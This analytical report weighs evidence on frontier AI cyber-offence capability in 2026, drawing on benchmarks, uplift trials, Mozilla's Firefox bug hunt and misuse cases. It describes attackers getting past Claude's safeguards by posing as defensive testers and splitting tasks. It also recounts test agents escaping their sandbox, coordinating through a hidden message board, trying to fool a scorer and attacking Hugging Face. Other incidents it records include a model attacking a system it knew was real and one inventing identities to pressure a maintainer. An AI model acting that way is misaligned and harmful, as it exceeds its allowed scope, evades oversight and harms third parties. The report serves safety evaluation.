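Wang and colleagues call the mitigations a meaningful barrier to taking over a complete browser, but they also write that the unreliability of today's agents "should not be interpreted as durable safety guarantees". Both conclusions seem right given their data.

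Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. A reduced-security test can fail to show either. Normal defences might have stopped an attack that succeeded in the test, and an attack might have failed only because the testers used too little time or too few tools.

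### The dispute over smaller models

Another criticism concerns G. Mythos Preview would add little if cheap models that anyone can download could already find the flaws that made it famous. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, made this case in April 2026 in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He reports that small open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when his company gave them Anthropic's showcase vulnerabilities. He concludes that the advantage comes much more from the system that security experts build around a model than from the model itself.

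The argument was widely quoted. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists people who quoted it, including the security experts Bruce Schneier, Davi Ottenheimer and Rock Lambros and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport. The essay objects that AISLE gave the small models a great deal of help, including telling them which parts of the code to look at and what kind of flaw to look for.

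In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep tested how much such help matters. None of the models it tried correctly found the vulnerability when they had to search the entire file. When given only the function that contained the flaw, they came closer but still didn't identify the main problem reliably. They could identify it reliably once they had a precise description of how the flaw worked.

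Semgrep's result weakens the claim that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview, because someone would first have had to locate the flaw. It doesn't refute Fort's point about systems. A company with good software for narrowing the search may get similar results from a cheaper model. G would be small for an attacker with such software, but most attackers don't have it, and a model that can search on its own helps them much more.

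In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that his company's system found three more vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This is better evidence for his view, because nobody had told the system where to look. But Fort's company has an interest in the conclusion, and finding three flaws that Anthropic's scan missed doesn't show that the system would have found the ones the scan caught.

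The dispute is also entirely about finding flaws, while Anthropic's main worry was exploitation. ExploitGym gives every model the flaw, the sort of help Fort's critics complained about, yet the open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited 4 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that the two replication efforts, one of them AISLE's, did not dispute the model's overall performance. These results suggest that in April 2026 Mythos Preview gave most attackers a modest advantage in spotting flaws once someone had narrowed the search, and a large advantage in exploiting them.

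That advantage shrinks with time, because the G of any restricted model falls as open-weight models catch up.

### What a model can do alone and what it adds to a person

ExploitGym and AISI's ranges measure how well the model does without human help. Uplift depends on how well a person does with the model, which can be better or worse than the model does alone. Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could turn a partial exploit into a working one. ExploitGym counts a partial exploit as a failure, so its score understates how useful the model is to an expert.

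Models can also mislead their users. *Decompiling the Synergy* (EURECOM, 2025) studied people using language models for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. When a model confidently suggested a vulnerability that didn't exist, experts frequently pursued it. The paper compares this with a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. Uplift may be negative for some users and tasks, which the product above can't represent.

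#### The RAND trial

The closest thing to a direct measurement of G is a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Each of the 157 participants had three simulated attacks to complete from start to finish. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half of the participants could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

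Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

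A non-significant result in a trial of this size is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If AI access truly raised novices' completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. RAND's trial had 157 participants in total, and some were not novices. The harder attacks are even less informative, because a task that nearly everyone fails with or without AI can't show which group did better.

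AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If so, 2025 models were better at creating new would-be attackers than at helping anyone complete an attack, and counting only completed attacks would miss this effect.

Refusals also hindered participants with AI access. Half had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial's estimate of the gain therefore includes the effect of safeguards, and multiplying it by a separate figure for A would count the safeguards twice.

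#### The same tasks with an agent

The trial's models were out of date by the time it was published. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stalled.

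Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks, and that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems. In the human trial, by contrast, people with a security background failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

This is plausible, because an operator who contributes nothing can be replaced by a novice. But no novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers knew that the challenges were solvable and could recognise a stalled process. One model also used progress that another had left on the target, which saved it time and money and may make some of the results look slightly better than they were. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from smarter models and how much from letting them act on their own.

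Autonomous success on tasks like these is now a better guide than the older human trial to what a novice could do. But the targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. They add that AI may also be strengthening defence, which an attack-only test does not measure.

#### Competitions and case studies

Hacking competitions offer larger samples but weaker comparisons. NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on the training platform Hack The Box, had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports an analysis of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The teams with AI completed significantly more challenges. But teams chose which category to enter, so the ones with AI may have been more skilled or more motivated from the start.

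The NeuroGrid and RAND results also differ on who benefits most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, whereas RAND's largest estimate was for novices. Both can be right, since RAND gave individuals a chatbot and the NeuroGrid teams were directing agents, but neither result is firm enough to settle who benefits most.

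Other designs are too small to estimate uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one inexperienced person who used an AI agent framework on a reconstruction of an earlier competition, and compared the result with those of 29 people who had taken part in the original. The study lasted almost a year and can describe in detail how a beginner learns with such tools, but with only one participant, researchers can't separate the effect of the AI from that person's talent and effort.

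### What a sound trial would need

None of these studies adequately measures how much a 2026 model helps a human attacker. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers fix the model version, check that the control group isn't secretly using AI, and state which people and tasks the result applies to. For new causal claims, it recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. At that level, detecting the improvement from 20% to 38% would take about 163 novices in each group, or more than 320 in total.

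The choice of control group is more important than its size. RAND compared people who had AI with people who didn't, which measures what AI as a whole adds. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it adds to the models attackers can already get, so the control group should have the best open-weight and public models, with good tools around them.

The trial would also need a group in which agents work alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) shows how to arrange this. During a live 24-hour contest, autonomous agents worked on the same new challenges as people using an AI assistant. In a randomised trial, the agent-only group would show whether the person or the model was limiting the result.

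Researchers would have to choose participants who resemble the attackers they are worried about. A student with one afternoon, for example, would poorly represent a criminal group with a budget and six months. Zhang proposes describing these attackers in advance by their technical skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

The tasks need to vary enough in difficulty that some people succeed and some fail in every group, and at least some of the networks need defenders who respond. Including defenders would let researchers measure D instead of guessing it. It would also make the trial much more expensive, because skilled defenders would have to be on duty for hundreds of attacks. Their skill would also affect the outcome.

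Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. RAND's trial took five months, and its results came out four months later. By then, a coding agent could do in an hour what the trial's participants couldn't do in a day. A developer that wants evidence on human uplift before a release would need to have the participants, networks and defenders in place before the model is ready.

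## Results against real software and live systems

No sound trial has measured how much a 2026 model helps an attacker, but models have done a good deal of work on real software. Mozilla, the security company Irregular and the British government have used them in authorised searches for flaws. AI developers and security companies have described attackers using them, and, separately, models under test have broken into real systems. These cases can be used to check the results of tests run with reduced security. Based on those tests, we would expect the best models to find serious flaws even in well-tested software, but to turn far fewer of them into attacks that work against normal protections.

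### Mozilla's search of Firefox

In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs from all sources. In April 2026 it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how its engineers did this.

Mozilla had built its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and checks what it produces. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each searching one file for flaws. Mozilla told the model that the code contained a bug and asked for a test case that triggered it. The harness could then run the test case and throw out claims that didn't hold up. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. People still chose many of the files to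 search, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes and the system around them.

It is hard to say how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the harness. The harness was already finding serious flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, which gives some support to Fort's argument that the system around a model matters a great deal. But Mozilla says that each better model improved the whole process. By its approximate breakdown, Mythos Preview found 308 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April, and other models in the same harness found 37. The comparison isn't fair, because Mozilla doesn't report how long it ran each model, and the older ones may already have found the easier bugs.

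#### How serious the bugs were

The figure of 271 drew suspicion at first. The public advisory for Firefox 150 listed only 41 CVEs (entries in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and credited Claude with only three. According to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026), SecurityWeek suggested the rest were probably minor defects or flaws attackers could not reach. Bruce Schneier had already called the model's launch a publicity exercise.

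Mozilla answered two weeks later that it had rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. The CVE count was low because Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under shared entries. Three such entries in this release covered 316 bugs, including some that people or older tools had found. The three CVEs that credited Claude were for a separate batch that Anthropic's researchers had sent in a couple of months earlier.

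SecurityWeek's guess was wrong, at least by Mozilla's ratings. Mythos Preview and the new harness found twelve times as many bugs as Opus 4.6 had earlier in the year, and about 66% were high-severity, compared with 64% (14 of 22) for Opus 4.6. Mozilla also published a dozen of the bug reports, including one on a 20-year-old bug and one on a bug that automated testing had long missed.

#### What the bugs show about exploits

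Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of memory error it causes, on the assumption that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. It generally doesn't build exploits, so a bug can be rated high without anyone having a working exploit. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but it doesn't show how many of the 180 bugs an attacker could have used. In Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, nearly all of Mythos Preview's exploits relied on two bugs. If the 180 resemble the crashes in that test, most would be hard to exploit, although even a few exploitable ones would be enough for an attacker.

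Several of the published bugs are sandbox escapes, the part of a browser attack that the Firefox 147 test left out. Mozilla looked for them under its own reduced-security condition, in which the model could change any Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox. This simulated an attacker who had already taken over that part of the browser. Mozilla's bounty programme for human researchers has similar rules. The flaws are real, but an attacker would need a separate exploit to take over the sandboxed code before using them. The 271 flaws include both sandbox escapes and the kind such an exploit would use, so a complete attack on Firefox was at least conceivable, but Mozilla reports no attempt to build one.

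Mozilla's logs also contain some of the best evidence that hardening works. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla locked those templates instead of fixing each bug separately. In the logs, the models tried this route many times and failed.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular tested exploitation more directly with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that the testers can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. The model may have to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration, so a solved challenge doesn't necessarily involve a zero-day.

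| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The improvement is large, but the experts' difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well a model will do. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The elite level may be an exception, since both models scored zero there, but those scores don't show how far off a first success might be.

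Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Another let a phone app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the organisations responsible.

Astra also took over the JavaScript engine of a common browser through a new and real flaw, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for this challenge. The result therefore has the same limitation as Anthropic's Firefox exploits. Irregular concludes that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own browser tests.

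Irregular's other two suites use constructed exercises. Astra averaged a 59% success rate across ten long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of them at least once. In short challenges, Astra scored 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research, where Sol had scored 94% and 85% respectively.

The evasion score hardly changed, from 51% for Sol to 52% for Astra. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two challenges it never solved must both have tested evasion. The challenges are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but a model can evidently get much better at breaking in without improving much at evading detection.

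### Two defensive trials in Britain

Irregular chose its targets in order to measure models. Two British government bodies instead searched systems of their own.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the platform. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and gave the models the goal of reaching other people's data or stealing login secrets.

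The most serious problem was a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. A model working alone and a security researcher steering a model each found it. One model needed less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed the chain. Unlike the planted routes on AISI's first ranges, it arose by accident in a system that engineers used every day.

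AISI also had a coding agent only read the source code. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but it took the most staff time overall because experienced engineers had to work out which problems were real. The model often exaggerated problems or missed protections elsewhere in the code. A model that never tests its ideas on the running system can easily report flaws that an attacker couldn't exploit.

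The platform's monitoring gives limited evidence about detection, which the ranges lacked. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did. A more advanced one detected some of their aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. AISI doesn't describe anyone stopping an agent, so the platform was monitored but not fully defended. Still, two companies that both say they have monitoring could have very different chances of noticing such an attack.

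In the other trial, teams from nine organisations searched public code from across the British government. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. The findings ranged from problems that departments already knew about, and had protected against in other ways, to critical flaws. One critical flaw would have let an outsider run code on the system that automates work on an important digital service. Departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407, but this is only weak evidence of how hard they would have been to exploit.

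The Centre concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. Several strong models did about equally well at scanning code inside a well-designed process. A stronger model seems to have had more of an advantage at Mozilla, most likely because years of automated testing and outside research had already removed the easier bugs from Firefox.

Neither British trial measured what the models added to existing methods. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, models traced flaws across several connected services, which ordinary scanners can't do. But the Centre doesn't report how many of the 407 flaws scanners would have found on their own.

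### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Evidence of misuse comes mostly from companies that saw part of an attack. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed attackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the attackers GTG-1002 and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

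Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tested stolen passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in perhaps four to six times per intrusion, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation.

Anthropic's account of what Claude did is authoritative because it had the records. It also has "high confidence" that GTG-1002 is a Chinese state-sponsored group, but that claim is harder to check because the report doesn't include the evidence or any technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

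The figure of 80 to 90% is Claude's share of the labour, not a measure of uplift. A skilled team might have achieved the same break-ins without Claude, only more slowly or against fewer targets. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude's errors also hindered them at times. Its output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

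In the campaign, real attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Wang and colleagues' test of OpenAI's filters didn't cover this approach. A score of zero on plain requests would have poorly predicted what these attackers could get from a public model, although the length of the operation eventually exposed them.

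### AI-written exploits in the attacks of 2026

In the 2025 campaign, the exploits were one part of a largely conventional operation. Several 2026 reports describe exploits that a model wrote or probably wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one in May, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered two more in September. Google reported another two in November, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) and OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

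| Case | Attacker | Evidence that AI was involved | Result against victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login bypass (May) | Criminals, unnamed | Style of the code | Possibly never used |
| GTG-50029 (September) | One French-speaking activist | Anthropic's records | Worked on at least four websites |
| GTG-10007 (September) | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha; no government named | Anthropic's records | Attempts on government devices, outcome not reported |
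| PaperCut (November) | Unnamed | Google thinks it probable | Launched against hundreds of organisations |
| exploit_agent (November) | Unnamed; some notes in Russian | The attack software itself | Stolen data, but no proven link to an AI exploit |

The login bypass was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. It bypassed the second step of a two-step login in a popular administration tool, so the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published reasons all concern the script's style, including textbook formatting and an invented severity score in the comments. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed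 Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* reports that the attackers used neither Google's Gemini nor Mythos. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but Google Threat Intelligence Group may have stopped them in time, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them.

GTG-50029 is the clearest case of a new AI-assisted exploit succeeding. In the spring of 2026, one person used Claude to develop and debug an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack created an administrator account without a valid password, and Anthropic could follow the work in the session. Unlike the exploits in ExploitBench, this one did not have to defeat memory protections.

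GTG-10007's work was closer to what those benchmarks measure. Its operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude analyse network and security devices around the clock, and write and test exploits on copies in their own lab. One of these processes yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several new flaws in one security product. It also tried to break into foreign governments' devices of the same kinds, but Anthropic doesn't tie any of the group's confirmed breaches to these exploits.

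The November cases involved known flaws. The exploit_agent software compares popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes and launches an exploit without human approval. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not give the number of victims or show that the system's exploits led to the stolen data on the server. The case is therefore good evidence that someone built an autonomous attacker, but weaker evidence that its attacks succeeded.

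Flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, show how quickly people can now turn patches into attacks. OKdiario reports that researchers had working AI-made exploits for two chained flaws within a day, and that an attacker was using the flaws against hundreds of organisations four days later.

Claims about autonomy also depend on what counts as a human role. *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the NCSC had not detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, in which people approved the important steps. Google's November finding is new because exploit_agent launched its attacks without such approval.

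### How the field results compare with the tests

The models rank in the same order on real systems as on ExploitBench. Astra beat Sol on ExploitBench by 100% to 78.5%, and it solved two and a half times as many challenges on FrontierCyber. The tasks differ, and Astra's ExploitBench score was already at the maximum, but the wider relative gap is consistent with what Wang and colleagues saw when they restored a target's defences. Both models also did far worse on FrontierCyber than on ExploitBench, so their ExploitBench scores would have greatly overestimated their success against arbitrary real products.

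Lee and Brumley gave models the patch for each flaw, and exploit_agent also starts from patches. This help is realistic, though it seemed generous in the tests. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that North Korean hackers have done related work, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

The tests are less realistic in that they tell the model, or at least the tester, whether an exploit worked. Attackers often have no automatic check, and GTG-1002 lost time to Claude's false claims. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after one pair of patches in October 2026. Security staff had to check them all, so even failed exploits made work that no benchmark measures. Capable attackers can get round the lack of a check by building a lab copy of the target, as GTG-10007 did.

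Exploit tests differ most from recorded intrusions in how attackers get in. The tests concentrate on memory flaws in hardened programs, but many of the recorded intrusions began with a stolen password or key. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a typical example from June, in which the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and then used an AI-written script to map the network. Anthropic found that most intrusions by suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group started with compromised credentials. Anthropic thinks the danger from AI lies more in speed and scale across the whole attack than in new exploits.

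Low exploit scores were therefore a poor reason to expect little misuse. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations with a 2025 model, months before any model did well even on the weakened tests. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). AISI's ranges, where stealing credentials is part of the task, resemble attacks like GTG-1002's more closely than the exploit benchmarks do.

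Real attacks can also move faster than the ranges suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over Zero Energy. One ShinyHunters intruder, using an older and weaker model, went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The company was presumably much less well protected than Zero Energy, and the token gave the intruder a head start. An organisation in that position would have less than 15 hours to respond.

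Evidence from real attacks only partly matches the test results on stealth. Google says that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, as the noisy agents on AISI's ranges did. But investigators mostly see the attackers they catch, so quieter ones may be missing from the record. Anthropic also describes an espionage operation, GTG-20006, whose agents kept rebuilding any malware that a security product detected until it passed. Anthropic ties the operation to Russian state espionage and says this attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The case doesn't contradict Irregular's flat evasion scores, because retrying in private against a known product is easier than staying hidden from a live team. But those scores understate how well a patient attacker can evade antivirus software.

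These attacks don't test the most alarming predictions, because none is known to have involved a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos-class models, added safeguards, and found no malicious cyber activity on them up to August 2026. Despite the restrictions, a private online group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Expert Insights. The recorded harm so far comes from models that did poorly on the exploit tests, so what attackers would do with a model that does well is still a forecast.

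## When tests reached real systems

In 2026, stronger models broke into real systems during cyber tests, with no attacker directing them. A realistic test gives the model what an attacker would have, often including internet access, and testers switch off the model's filters to see its full ability. Both choices are reasonable, but together they remove much of what would protect outsiders if the test went wrong.

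### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it.

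The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or to communicate with one another. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that gave them access to the internet. They also used the service as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

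According to the technical report OpenAI published, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The benchmark's design contributed to this. Some of ExploitGym's flaws may not be exploitable, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents soon had the right flags without exploiting the assigned flaw. But they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an exploit used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

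Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Either way, a rule that Wang and colleagues had added to make scores more meaningful gave the agents a reason to continue after they had the flag.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided it didn't have to stop. The package service broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

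### Misconfigured tests at a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

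In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

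The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that the cases were not a controlled comparison. The scenarios and evidence differed between cases, so they only weakly support a trend.

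In a post on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) describes a similar accident in Irregular's environment. An OpenAI model exploited a basic flaw in a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs, which the post doesn't name. When several developers rely on the same outside tester for an independent check, a single configuration mistake can affect them all.

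### The AI Security Institute's July incident

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%), but these percentages don't reliably indicate how often either model would do this again. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It left accounts and files for other agents to use, and later agents found them, so the runs were not independent. Sol's agent reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

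In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and no technical barrier would have stopped it otherwise.

The test was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

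### What the break-ins show about capability

These incidents are unusually direct evidence of what models can do outside a test, because nobody had planted an attack route and the victims had their normal protections and staff. OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The Hugging Face breach clearly supports the claim that agents can attack production environments, but it is harder to judge whether this one was hardened. The agents started from passwords and keys that users had exposed in public, although they also needed several previously unknown flaws.

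The incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the agents picked their own targets and went where they found an opening. One research model scanned 9,000 targets and broke into one, which shows how strong this selection can be. The breaches Anthropic reported also relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so they are better evidence that some real organisations are easy targets than that the models are exceptionally skilled.

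The agents also ran with their filters off and with resources that few customers would have. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and let some reason for far longer than its products allow. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

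ExploitGym and AISI's ranges score each run separately, so they are not designed to measure what a group like this can do. An attacker who can pay for hundreds of cooperating agents might achieve more than single-run scores suggest. It's hard to say how much more, because the agents also got in one another's way and never found a general method of fooling the scorer in the period Wijk and colleagues studied.

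The incidents also provide rare evidence on detection, which AISI's ranges without a response team can't measure. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they first ran code on its servers. By then they had copied private data. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. These are only a few cases, and an attack that a defender stopped in the first minutes might never have come to light. Still, they suggest that a defender with some monitoring may not stop an agent in time.

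### Did the models do what they were told?

Some observers objected that these results were unsurprising because the model had been told to hack. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* reports this objection and Bruce Schneier's response. He thought the agents in AISI's test had gone well beyond their assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". He compared them to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted. AISI's prompt listed the networks to attack and named some systems as off-limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet.

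The objection is most convincing for the incidents at Anthropic. Its models were told to break into a target and were falsely assured that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). But Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had worked out that the system was real.

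The objection is much weaker for Hugging Face. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to take part for that reason. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is consistent with the other evidence, because an agent can intend no damage and still go ahead without permission.

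This dispute affects which safeguards testers need. If models overstep because nobody told them the limits, a clearer prompt would prevent most incidents. If they disregard limits they have understood, testers need barriers that work whatever the model does.

### Two simulations, two pictures of Astra

In response to the breach, OpenAI ran a decoy test on very hard ExploitGym tasks to see whether its models would do something similar again. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoy in 56% of runs and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol exploited the decoy in 53% of cases, which is the figure OpenAI gives in Astra's system card.

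AISI ran a different simulation and found that Astra did attack targets outside its task. Other AI models simulated the network's response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system. Gooding summarises the results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hardest ExploitGym tasks | Hard challenges with earlier failed attempts |
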